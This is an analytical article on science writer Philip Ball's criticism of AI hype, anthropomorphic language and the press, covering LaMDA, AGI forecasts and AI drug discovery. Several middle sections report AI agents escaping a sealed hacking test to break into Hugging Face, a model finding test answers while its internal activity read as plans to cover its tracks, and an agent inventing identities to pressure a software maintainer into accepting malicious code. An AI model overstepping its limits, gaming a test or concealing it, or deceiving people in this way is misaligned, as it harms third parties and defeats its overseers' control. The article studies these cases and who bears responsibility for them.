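# Philip Ball's critique of AI hype and of how AI is discussed in public

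## Who Philip Ball is and what he has argued about AI

Philip Ball is a British science writer and a former editor at the journal *Nature*. Since 2020 he has published magazine essays and columns about artificial intelligence, nearly all for general readers. They are at least as much about how people discuss AI as about the technology itself. Ball objects to journalists and engineers who attribute a mind to software, to company heads who hype AI by promising far more than the evidence supports, and to an industry that, in his view, has chosen the questions everyone else debates.

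Ball took a degree in chemistry at Oxford and, according to his *Physics World* author page, a doctorate in physics at Bristol. He then spent more than twenty years at *Nature*, first as an editor for the physical sciences and later as a consultant editor, according to his website. He now works freelance and has written more than 30 books, on subjects from colour to quantum mechanics. He has a weekly column in *The New World*, a British magazine of politics and culture, and a regular one in *Chemistry World*. He is also science editor of the *Marginalia Review* and writes regularly for the monthly *Prospect*. He is not an AI researcher, and when his articles become technical he relies on people who are. One of them, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, appears in his articles in 2020, 2023 and 2026.

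During his years at *Nature*, Ball formed a view of how experts ought to raise an alarm. In *Philip Ball on the Interplay of Science, Society, and the Quest* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he recalled handling leading climate papers when people were first voicing worries about warming. He said the scientists took great care not to claim more than their data allowed, and he thought this was why people can trust their conclusions today. He conceded that this care may also have delayed the warning. Elsewhere in the interview he complained that drug companies underreport results that undercut their message. Neither remark was about AI, but he applies the same standards in his AI articles, where he asks how a forecaster arrived at a number and what the forecaster's company has to sell. People who warn early about AI could use his concession about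 delay against him.

Ball (2026) makes his central claim in a recent column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He tells readers that rather than fear extinction, they should be "worrying more about the way the technology is being discussed". He also calls the dangers of AI "real and present", names fraud and deepfakes among them, and asks for urgent legislation. His point is that a public that discusses AI badly will regulate the wrong things, or nothing.

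### Some terms

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM is built on a neural network, a web of simple connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections until the network produces the right outputs. The largest models have billions or even trillions of these adjustable values, and nobody can tell just by looking at them why a model gave a particular answer.

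Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but Ball uses the term for machines that match or outdo humans at any cognitive task. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pleasure or pain. It differs from intelligence, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything, and an animal may well feel pain even if it could never learn chess. In the debates Ball writes about, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction.

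Much of Ball's irritation is with people who assume that AGI, sentience and the capacity to do great harm imply one another. A machine could in principle qualify as AGI without being sentient, and a machine that is neither could still do great harm.

### "The AI delusion" (2020)

The first of the essays, *The AI delusion*, appeared in Prospect's March 2020 issue under the title *Android dreams*. It reviews two books about the state of the field: *Rebooting AI*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. It also reviews a book about consciousness by the neuroscientist Christof Koch.

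Ball begins with the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Ball points out that Turing meant it as a thought experiment, which asks what grounds we would have for denying that a machine thinks if nothing in its answers distinguished it from a person. The test had already lost its interest as a practical hurdle. When a program posing as a Ukrainian teenager fooled a panel of judges at the Royal Society in 2014, serious researchers were unimpressed.

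Mitchell, Marcus and Davis, whose books Ball was reviewing, worried that the AI systems of the day found patterns in data but had no common sense to check them against. Changing a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, could make a program confidently label a puppy an ostrich. Cameras wrongly reported that people with east Asian eyes had blinked. A system that works 99 per cent of the time can still kill someone if it is driving a car. Ball therefore agreed with them that the danger lay in "unthinking applications of inadequate systems" and not in a robot takeover.

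On this account, people do better because they have expectations about how objects and other people behave. A small child does not need 10,000 pictures of cats to recognize one. In Ball's language example, "Mary was worried about her grandmother because she had been ill", any reader knows that "she" is the grandmother, though grammar alone does not settle it. Programmers had tried to supply such knowledge as long lists of facts, which failed because there are always more facts. Ball saw more promise in systems that learn from experience as children do. He judged Marcus and Davis's proposals sound but hardly iconoclastic, since companies such as IBM were already exploring many of them.

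The essay then moves, less tidily, from intelligence to consciousness. Mitchell thought human-level AI was "really, really far away". Ball doubted that the phrase meant anything unless the system was conscious of itself, and he quoted a physicist who compared trying to get there through better imitation to hoping that an aeroplane will lay an egg if it flies fast enough. Koch's book gave Ball a theory to support the physicist's point. Integrated information theory starts from features that every experience has, such as being unified and having a definite content, and works out what kind of physical system could support them. It holds that the system's past state must act on its future state. A circuit that only passes information forward, from input to output, does not act on itself in this way, so on Koch's view today's computers will never be conscious, however clever they become.

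Ball presented this as one theory among many, with no resolution in sight. He did not mention that it is in tension with his own preceding comment about human-level AI, which linked intelligence to consciousness, while Koch wants to separate them.

### Minds of other kinds (2022 and 2023)

In 2022 Ball published *The Book of Minds*, subtitled as a guide to "Ourselves and Other Beings, from Animals to AI to Aliens". He later gave a talk at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States called "The Space of Possible Minds". In this picture, the human mind is one of many possible kinds. This matters for anthropomorphic language, meaning words such as "knows" or "wants" that describe a machine as if it had a human mind. Anyone who uses them has assumed, usually without noticing, that a machine mind would have to be similar to ours.

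The year the book came out, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Ball called the claim absurd in the New Statesman (2022) that June and asked why it had set off a week of feverish media debate. He acknowledged in passing that whether AI could ever be sentient is an interesting question.

A year later, with ChatGPT in wide use, he returned to the subject at length in Prospect. *Can machines think?*, which ran in the Summer 2023 issue as *Can it think?*, begins with the alarm over the new chatbots and then turns to a change of goal that Ball believes the field has never acknowledged. The founders of AI wanted machines that think, and they tried to write down the rules of human thought. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Their successors gave up on rules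 and trained networks to find correlations instead, which worked far better but had little to do with how people reason. AI was still described as an effort to build a humanlike intelligence.

Ball reported that experts disagreed about whether the new models understood anything. A team at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, had tested GPT-4 and described it as an early and incomplete AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI group at Google, thought LLMs grasped the concepts behind their words. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that GPT-4 "doesn't even know there is a world", and Marcus said that such systems only match patterns. Ball leaned towards the sceptics. He thought many of Microsoft's tasks were parlour tricks, such as proving in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He also held that nobody can grasp love or warmth from text alone, because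 they "must be experienced".

That last argument seems to prove too much, since people blind from birth talk competently about colour. A stronger argument in the essay concerns psychologists' tests for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. A person's pass is informative because people reason in more or less the same way. An LLM may reach the same answer by a statistical shortcut, which may be almost impossible to find because the model has so many adjustable values. Ball compares this to a modern laptop programmed to behave exactly like a 1980s Atari, even though the underlying software is entirely different.

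This reasoning also limits the sceptic, because if good answers cannot establish understanding, they cannot rule it out either. Ball accepted that. "We do not know what kinds of mind these machines have", he wrote, and he took up a suggestion from Mitchell and the complexity theorist David Krakauer that LLMs might be on the way to a nonhuman form of understanding. He proposed that researchers probe machines much as they probe animals, without assuming a mind like ours. He also found the idea of AGI parochial. Human abilities are a somewhat arbitrary bundle that evolved for one ecological niche, and he questioned why AI should aim to match them. The risk he saw is that AI comes to have real intelligence and people misuse it because they mistake it for the human kind.

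The rest of the essay is about more immediate harms. Anyone could use an LLM to produce hundreds of fake academic papers claiming that bleach cures Covid. The models made up facts and citations, and they reproduced the prejudices in their training text. Microsoft's team found that GPT-4 used "she" for paediatricians 9 per cent of the time, although 72 per cent of paediatricians are women. Companies had released these products to the public with hardly any regulation, and Ball asked readers to imagine a drug industry that worked that way. He was evidently sympathetic to Marcus's proposal that governments license AI like medicines, after tests for efficacy and side effects.

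### The articles of 2025 and 2026

From 2025, Ball wrote more about the people promoting AI than about the technology itself. On 2 July 2025 he published an article in *New Scientist* headlined "The dangers of so-called AI experts believing their own hype". That autumn he wrote a column for *The New World*, *AI is a bubble that is going to burst*, which he also posted on his Substack newsletter. In it he blamed a starstruck technology press for helping AI companies to mislead governments and investors.

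The September 2026 column on "apocalyptic fantasies" followed a burst of news coverage in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction within a decade at one in ten or more. Three weeks later, Ball wrote in *Prospect*, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of that debate. He said he mainly objected to the framing, meaning the choice of words, questions and spokespeople that determines what a debate is about.

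In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers that many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their subject. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, Ball (2026) called the proof "truly a milestone event".

### What stayed the same and what moved

Several of his views have barely shifted. In all three *Prospect* essays he sets aside the story of an AI takeover. He has always granted that AI is useful. He praised machine translation in 2020, and in his column on the AI bubble he wrote that AI already assists scientific and medical research. He has called for regulation since at least 2023. He has never accepted that a network will become conscious merely because it is large, though he treats machine sentience as an open question in principle.

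His tone on that last point may have hardened. A 2026 column listed on *Philip Ball*, The New World's page for his work, has the headline "Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious", aimed at the computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. According to the line beneath it, what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is. Editors usually write such lines, so they are weak evidence of his views. Taken literally, this one would count against consciousness in any machine not built like a brain, which goes further than the New Statesman article did.

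His estimate of what AI can do has changed much more. In 2020 he used the sentence about Mary and her grandmother to illustrate the kind of knowledge that machines lacked. In 2023 he used a nearly identical sentence, about Alice and her sick mother, and reported that LLMs "seem pretty good at coping" with such cases. Prime numbers provide a larger example. Proving an ancient theorem about them in mock Shakespeare was a parlour trick, but three years later a machine had proved the hardest conjecture about them, and Ball acknowledged this ungrudgingly. A defender of the 2023 essay could fairly answer that a proof is still the manipulation of symbols and tells us little about understanding. If so, Ball's doubts about understanding no longer help much in predicting what the machines will do next.

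If anything, Ball has become firmer in denying that LLMs understand. The 2023 essay left room for a strange new kind of understanding, but by autumn 2025 he listed "true understanding of concepts" among the powers that people wrongly ascribe to LLMs, and added that AGI was not around the corner. His standard for human-level AI had also changed. In 2020 he could make no sense of it without self-awareness, whereas the definition of AGI in the bubble column mentions only performance at cognitive tasks. The later definition is easier to test, so he could more easily be proved wrong if the machines keep improving.

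## Attributing minds and motives to machines

Ball bases his complaint about anthropomorphic language largely on two episodes. In 2022 a Google engineer decided that a chatbot had feelings, and in 2026 journalists reported that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue". Ball sees much the same error in both, but they differ because talking about a machine's goals can be useful even if the machine feels nothing.

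### LaMDA and the engineer

The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* says the affair began on 11 June 2022, when the *Washington Post* reported that Google had suspended Blake Lemoine for arguing that its language model LaMDA might be sentient. Lemoine said that if he had not known LaMDA was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics". WashU's *Google’s ‘Sentient’ Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future* quotes him as saying, "I know a person when I talk to it."

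One premise of Ball's reply in the New Statesman is that people see minds too readily. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced about a third of its judges that it was human, in large part because it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian, and people forgive odd answers from a child writing in a second language. Experts are also prone to seeing minds in machines. An early user of LaMDA admitted in the essay *Do large language models understand us?* that it can be very hard to shake the idea of a "who" on the other side of the screen.

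A conversation also could not show whether the machine had feelings, however well it went. Turing devised his test to avoid the question of whether machines think, which he considered too vague to discuss. Passing it shows only how a program behaves. Lemoine was in effect running the test on himself, and the result was his own certainty that the machine was sentient.

Ball's next premise is that such systems work by finding patterns in how words are used. A translation program can correctly translate the two meanings of "right" in "right hand" and "right answer" because it has found which words tend to occur together. It needs no concept of a hand or an answer. On Ball's account, LaMDA's replies came from patterns of the same kind. LaMDA had no friends or family, but when Lemoine asked what gave it pleasure, it mentioned spending time with them because people often say such things.

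That left Lemoine's defenders with the argument that "you just don't know". Ball thought this was very weak evidence of sentience, and he was right, because the same could be said of a thermostat. The week of excited coverage troubled him more. If the public and even some engineers see a text predictor as a person, they understand the technology too poorly to judge where it is safe to use.

### Sentience, understanding and reliability

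This argument conflates three claims that need different evidence: that LaMDA was not sentient, that it did not understand what it said, and that nobody should rely on systems like it. The reply about friends and family shows that LaMDA's statements about itself were not trustworthy, which refutes most of Lemoine's case. It cannot show that LaMDA felt nothing, because a person who makes up a story about a holiday is still conscious.

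Of Ball's claims, the one about understanding has held up worst. "It finds statistical patterns" describes the task a network is trained to do but leaves open what the network builds to do it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have since investigated this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which would not happen if the model were merely a table of which words go together.

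The same work also supports some of Ball's caution. The model's explanation of how it had added two numbers described the carry-the-one method taught in schools, but the network had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The explanation was once again wrong, and, as Ball argued in 2023, a correct answer can hide an unfamiliar process.

Whether today's models understand depends on what "understanding" means, and Ball never quite settles on a definition. If it means using an idea correctly in new circumstances, recent models have a good deal of it, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe in any other way. If it requires having experienced the things that words refer to, as his remarks about love and warmth suggest, then the claim about understanding becomes the claim about sentience, and no mathematical proof could count against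 it.

Ball's doubts about reliability hold up better, though for a different reason from the one he gave. In 2022 the worry was that the systems knew too little to be trusted. A model that can break out of a test environment is hardly ignorant, yet it did something its makers had not intended. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a related case at Anthropic, in which the model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text, and the text was about how the model could cover its tracks. This does not establish that the model had a guilty conscience, since the tool puts everything into English, a language made for describing people. But dismissing the text as anthropomorphism would have meant ignoring a useful warning.

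Ball's view of sentience is better supported. In 2023 a group led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from the leading scientific theories. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful because he suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and Koch, whose theory Ball described in 2020, rules out consciousness in conventional computers.

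None of these views gives any reason to think that sentience will appear once a network is large enough, and the human brain offers some evidence against the idea. The cerebellum holds roughly four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. Ball's point about scale therefore seems sound, but it is less decisive than it was in 2022. Besides making their models bigger, developers have since built agents, systems that carry out long series of actions and adjust to the results. Agency is one of the indicators on Butlin and Long's list, and an argument about size does not address it, though it does not prove that agents feel anything.

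### "Gone rogue"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had got out of a supposedly sealed test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said the agent "ran amok", and many other headlines used similar language.

Ball complained that such reports made the model sound "like some silicon serial killer" and deflected responsibility from the company. He cited Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and that its engineers inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. These were human decisions and mistakes. He also cited Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham, on how the event was described. An outside report on the incident described the agents as if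 they were a firm's staff, with "coordinators" and "recruiters" who ran "workstreams". Nerlich observed that the report never cast the corporations themselves as the principal investigators, with norms and ethics to answer for. She has followed this kind of language for a decade, and Nerlich (2026) is a reading guide to about 50 of her blog posts on AI and metaphor.

The case against OpenAI is strong. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had deliberately removed or reduced the guardrails to see what the models could do without them. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport cited *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI had been warned its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff were "unsurprised" when one occurred. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called talk of autonomy and intent a "convenient framing"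 that lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, called this "accountability laundering", a phrase from the AI researcher Kate Crawford. As Crawford describes it, designers, deployers, business clients and users can all say that nobody yet knows which of them is responsible.

Anthropomorphic words are less clearly to blame. OpenAI itself reported the missing guardrails, the fact that most embarrasses it, in a blog post. Ball objects to the talk of "recruiters", which makes the agents sound like people, but he objects equally to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaking of agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus, which has no mind. Both descriptions leave out the company, and a writer can do that without attributing a mind to anything.

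Ball goes further and writes that the AI "was not out of control", because its operators could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. This is hard to accept, because an off switch gives operators little control if they don't know when to use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered only several days later that its own models were involved. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard recalled his surprise when OpenAI announced that it had begun to monitor an agent's full sequence of actions, since he had assumed it already did. This objection to Ball's claim does not weaken Mitchell's criticism of OpenAI's security and, if anything, makes it more damaging to the company.

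### Goals without a villain

People who dislike the word "rogue" often add that the machine only did as it was told. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes one expert who called switching off safeguards "a human decision" and another, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, who said the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both experts can be right, because people chose the goal and removed the guardrails, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

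Seth sided with Woodward when he discussed a similar case on the BBC, saying Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The details Ahmed gives make this difficult to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that an agent running on an Anthropic model had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute said such risks had appeared "without specific prompting".

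Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" for the OpenAI agent only in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that it had developed malicious goals. He also thought the company was at fault. "You're building the AI", he said. "You have to be able to contain it."

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom argues that the phrase "it didn't go rogue" should not reassure anyone, because it can be true even of an AI that causes a catastrophe. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. It never replaces its goal with one of its own, and the catastrophe follows from how competently it pursues the goal it was given. Astral Codex Ten gives an account of how real models come to resemble this imaginary one. Companies want agents that can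 finish long tasks, so they train them on coding and hacking and reward success, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success, including behaviour nobody wanted.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance. When playing chess against a computer, it is useful to assume that it wants to win, whatever is going on in its circuits, because the assumption helps predict its moves. An engineer who assumes that a model "wants" a high score will look for ways it could cheat. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor whom Haggstrom criticizes for rejecting the word "rogue", himself said that OpenAI's staff had underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route to its objective. Anthropomorphizing the model a little more might have helped them anticipate this.

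Descriptions of machines can also be judged by whether they help predict behavior, a test that Ball's column does not offer. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticizes an online post called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which said the agents in the OpenAI incident "felt" frustration, "sacrificed" themselves for the swarm and were "brave comrades". Those words don't help predict anything that "pursued a high score" does not already predict. They also attribute feelings to the agents, so Ball's objection applies in full here.

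None of this excuses the company. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos said that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. He also blamed competition for leaving companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own. Gary Marcus, on whom Ball relied heavily in his LaMDA article, reacted similarly in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, calling the event a wake-up call and saying that the industry would probably slow down only if companies were liable for the harm they cause.

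*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) points out that, under existing law, an employer generally cannot escape liability by saying that an employee acted autonomously, and that the same standard could apply to a company that deploys an AI agent. Employers can be liable even though employees undoubtedly have minds, so a company could be liable for an AI agent's mistakes whether or not the agent has a mind.

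### Does the wording matter?

Ball's argument about responsibility holds only if anthropomorphic language is common in the news and makes people blame companies less. Researchers can test both claims.

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, examined how often news writers use "mental verbs" such as "learns", "means", "needs" and "understands" with AI or ChatGPT. They searched a database of more than 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries. Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that they expected to find these pairings everywhere but found them fairly rare. Many of the pairings they did find did not attribute a mind or motive to AI in context, as when a journalist writes that AI needs regulation. Mackiewicz concluded that strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake.

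*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite. Annotators read 49 articles, collected from BBC News, the *New York Times* and the *Register* in May and June 2023, sentence by sentence. In 43 of the articles, or 88 per cent, at least one sentence was anthropomorphic to some degree. But of the 756 sentences that made a claim, only 7.3 per cent were explicitly anthropomorphic, with verbs such as "knows" or "understands", and another 17.2 per cent were ambiguous, like "the model learnt". The average article had about four such sentences, most of them ambiguous, among fifteen that made a claim. Neither study is much use for understanding the summer of 2026, because "went rogue" contains no mental verb and Shardlow and colleagues collected their articles three years before the incident.

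*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the feared effect on readers with a self-driving car that crashes. People may talk about the car's poor judgment when the responsibility lies with its developers, operators or manufacturer. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether wording has such effects in an experiment with 815 people in the United States (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. Half of these readers had a version with anthropomorphic wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user,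 the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility in several cases where AI had caused harm.

The wording made little or no difference to how much responsibility people gave developers, whether the texts were about LLMs or recommendation systems. For the LLM texts, the result on blame for the AI itself was inconclusive. The plain version of the text on recommendation systems also put the companies back into the sentences, as the people who "use them to strongly influence" what customers buy. That did not shift responsibility towards developers either, which bears directly on Nerlich's complaint. An earlier experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues, which Hou and colleagues cite, found no effect of anthropomorphic wording on trust.

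A separate group of 97 participants read articles about AI catastrophe, and their opinion of AI's effect on society became much more negative. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, favoured an effect by more than 100,000 to one. An article's content could therefore change opinions in under an hour, while its choice of verbs hardly did. This weakens Ball's case less than it seems to, because leaving out a fact such as "OpenAI switched off the safeguards" changes a news report's content. The experiment also used calm explanatory articles in a single sitting, so it cannot rule out an effect from years of headlines about rogue machines.

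There is some evidence that believing machines have minds, as opposed to just using words that imply it, is associated with a shift of blame. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents such as an image search that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average they assigned 40 per cent to the programmers, 35 to the company, 8 to the AI and the rest to the government. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed the company less, by about 3 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the correlation does not show that the belief caused the leniency.

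*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to the OpenAI case. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI, by 87 points out of 100 to 47. When the AI had chosen the method itself, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74, so describing the machine as autonomous did shift blame away from a human. When the scenario also included a developer who had neglected to run safety tests, participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the harm as the AI, and the user's share of the responsibility shrank further. OpenAI had both built the system and set its task, so a reader who excused the company as the user would still have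 reason to blame it as the developer.

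## Company promises and the press that repeats them

Ball's other main complaint about AI companies is that their leaders make enormous promises that go unchallenged. He says a leader with a Nobel prize or a reputation for genius is spared the questions a stranger would face. Interviewers do not check the predictions with a specialist, he argues, and investors and ministers act on them. In his column on the AI bubble, he attributed the technology press's deference to a "cult of personality". In September 2026 he added that Keir Starmer's government had seemed "totally in thrall" to hype about what AI would do for the economy.

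Gary Marcus had described much the same process in Fortune (2024), writing that polished rhetoric and a "mostly pliable media" led investors to overspend and fooled government leaders. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about what a system does, or can do, that lacks rigorous support from evidence or theory, and traces much of it to researchers. They test systems in tidy laboratory conditions, treat a high benchmark score as proof of a general ability, and depend on investors who expect quick results. A journalist can therefore report an expert accurately and still pass on hype. This usefully corrects Ball, who mostly blames executives and reporters.

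Ball does not think the executives are lying, and he wrote in September that many people who make utopian or apocalyptic claims "seem genuinely to believe them". In his New Scientist article the year before, he argued that success in one area lends authority to guesses about another. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. Radiologists ignored him, and Ball wondered how much more weight the advice would have carried if Hinton had already won his Nobel prize.

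### The end of disease

The New Scientist article begins with an interview with Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, broadcast in April 2025 on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Hassabis had shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He began cautiously, saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". When the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so. His first remark also appears in a podcast by Dattani and Trefethen, *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*.

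CBS News' own write-up, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, reports Hassabis's prediction about disease without comment from anyone who develops drugs, which is what Ball complains about. It also reports Hassabis saying that AI systems lacked imagination and did not seem self-aware, so he did not exaggerate everything. Derek Lowe, a chemist who has spent decades in drug discovery, wrote that statements like the one about disease made him want to stare silently out of a window and mutter to himself.

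Ball has not been consistent about who made the claim. He credits Hassabis in his New Scientist article and his September 2026 column, but credits Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the bubble column and the copy in his newsletter, *When the bubble bursts*. Altman has said something vaguer, in a blog post quoted by the online publication Transformer, where he wrote that "maybe", with enough computing power, AI could work out how to cure cancer. Ball's credit to Altman looks like a mistake, which is awkward because the column is about journalists who do not check things.

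Hassabis also told CBS that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long the whole process takes, according to Fortune (2026), and much of that time goes to testing drugs in people. Even if AI designed a perfect molecule in weeks, a company would still need years to show that it was safe and that it worked.

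### What AlphaFold contributes

A protein is a long chain of chemical units called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a shape that affects what will stick to it. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein and blocking it, as some HIV drugs do. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take years. AlphaFold learned which amino acid sequences go with which shapes by training on structures that biologists had already worked out. According to Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022), AlphaFold had by then predicted the shapes of 214 million proteins. DeepMind rated 35 per cent of the predictions highly accurate and another 45 per cent good enough for many kinds of research.

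Lowe admires all this. But in *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, published in Chemistry World, he objects that not knowing a protein's shape very rarely holds up a drug project. Chemists make a compound, test it on the protein or on living cells, and use the results to decide what to make next. A predicted shape may give them ideas, but it cannot replace the tests or show how the body will break the compound down or whether it is toxic. About 85 per cent of drugs that reach human trials fail, either because researchers chose the wrong protein to target or because the drug did something nobody had foreseen, and knowing the protein's structure prevents neither problem.

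Part of the 2022 case is now out of date. The medicinal chemist Ash Jogalekar told Prospect that knowing a protein's structure did not let anyone accurately predict how tightly a drug would bind to it. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded in 2021, now has a system that estimates this, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains. The company reports that its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 (2024) on a difficult test of how drug molecules fit into proteins. It told Scientific American that it did not plan to reveal how the system works, so other scientists cannot easily tell what produced the improvement.

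Lowe's argument about failed trials has held up better. Dubach summarizes a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug treats the disease, about 40 per cent passed, about the same rate as other drugs.

Better results in Phase 1 raise the overall success rate less than one might expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's rough figures for all drugs: 70 per cent move on from Phase 1, 33 per cent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven drugs in a hundred get through all three phases. Raising the Phase 1 figure to 90 per cent would bring that to only about eight. As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval in the United States. The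 regulator is expected to decide on the candidate closest to approval, zasocitinib, in early 2027, though people dispute how much AI contributed to it.

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) makes a case against the specialists too. According to the article, AI researchers' own knowledge often hindered progress, which came when they let more powerful computers take over, and biologists are now learning the same thing. AlphaFold fits this pattern, but it had unusual advantages. As Transformer points out, DeepMind had a large, clean database of known protein structures to train it on, and scientists already had ways to check the answers. No such database exists for cancer, a name that covers more than 200 diseases. Building one would take years of measurements in living animals and people.

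Hassabis told Endpoints News that his hopes for faster drug discovery depended on half a dozen more breakthroughs the size of AlphaFold. At a Google event in May 2026 he spoke of "one day solving all disease", with no deadline, and The Verge still responded with an article headed *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* (2026). Some of the press had evidently become less starstruck than Ball describes. That summer Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" and that most people found talk of curing cancer deceptive.

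In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) nevertheless announced that it had raised $5 billion, before its first drugs had reached clinical trials. The investors included the UK government, through its Sovereign AI Fund. Amodei has also called for changes to drug regulation based on treatments he expects AI to produce. Such investments and calls for policy change are the last step in Ball's account of hype, although an investor could sensibly back Isomorphic without believing that disease will end by 2035.

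### Betting on AGI

Ball denied that AGI was just around the corner, without giving a date or a test. He has been right so far, since no system yet matches people at every cognitive task. But Hassabis told CBS in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and it is hard to say whether he and Ball disagree.

Marcus made a forecast that could be proved wrong. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

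- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

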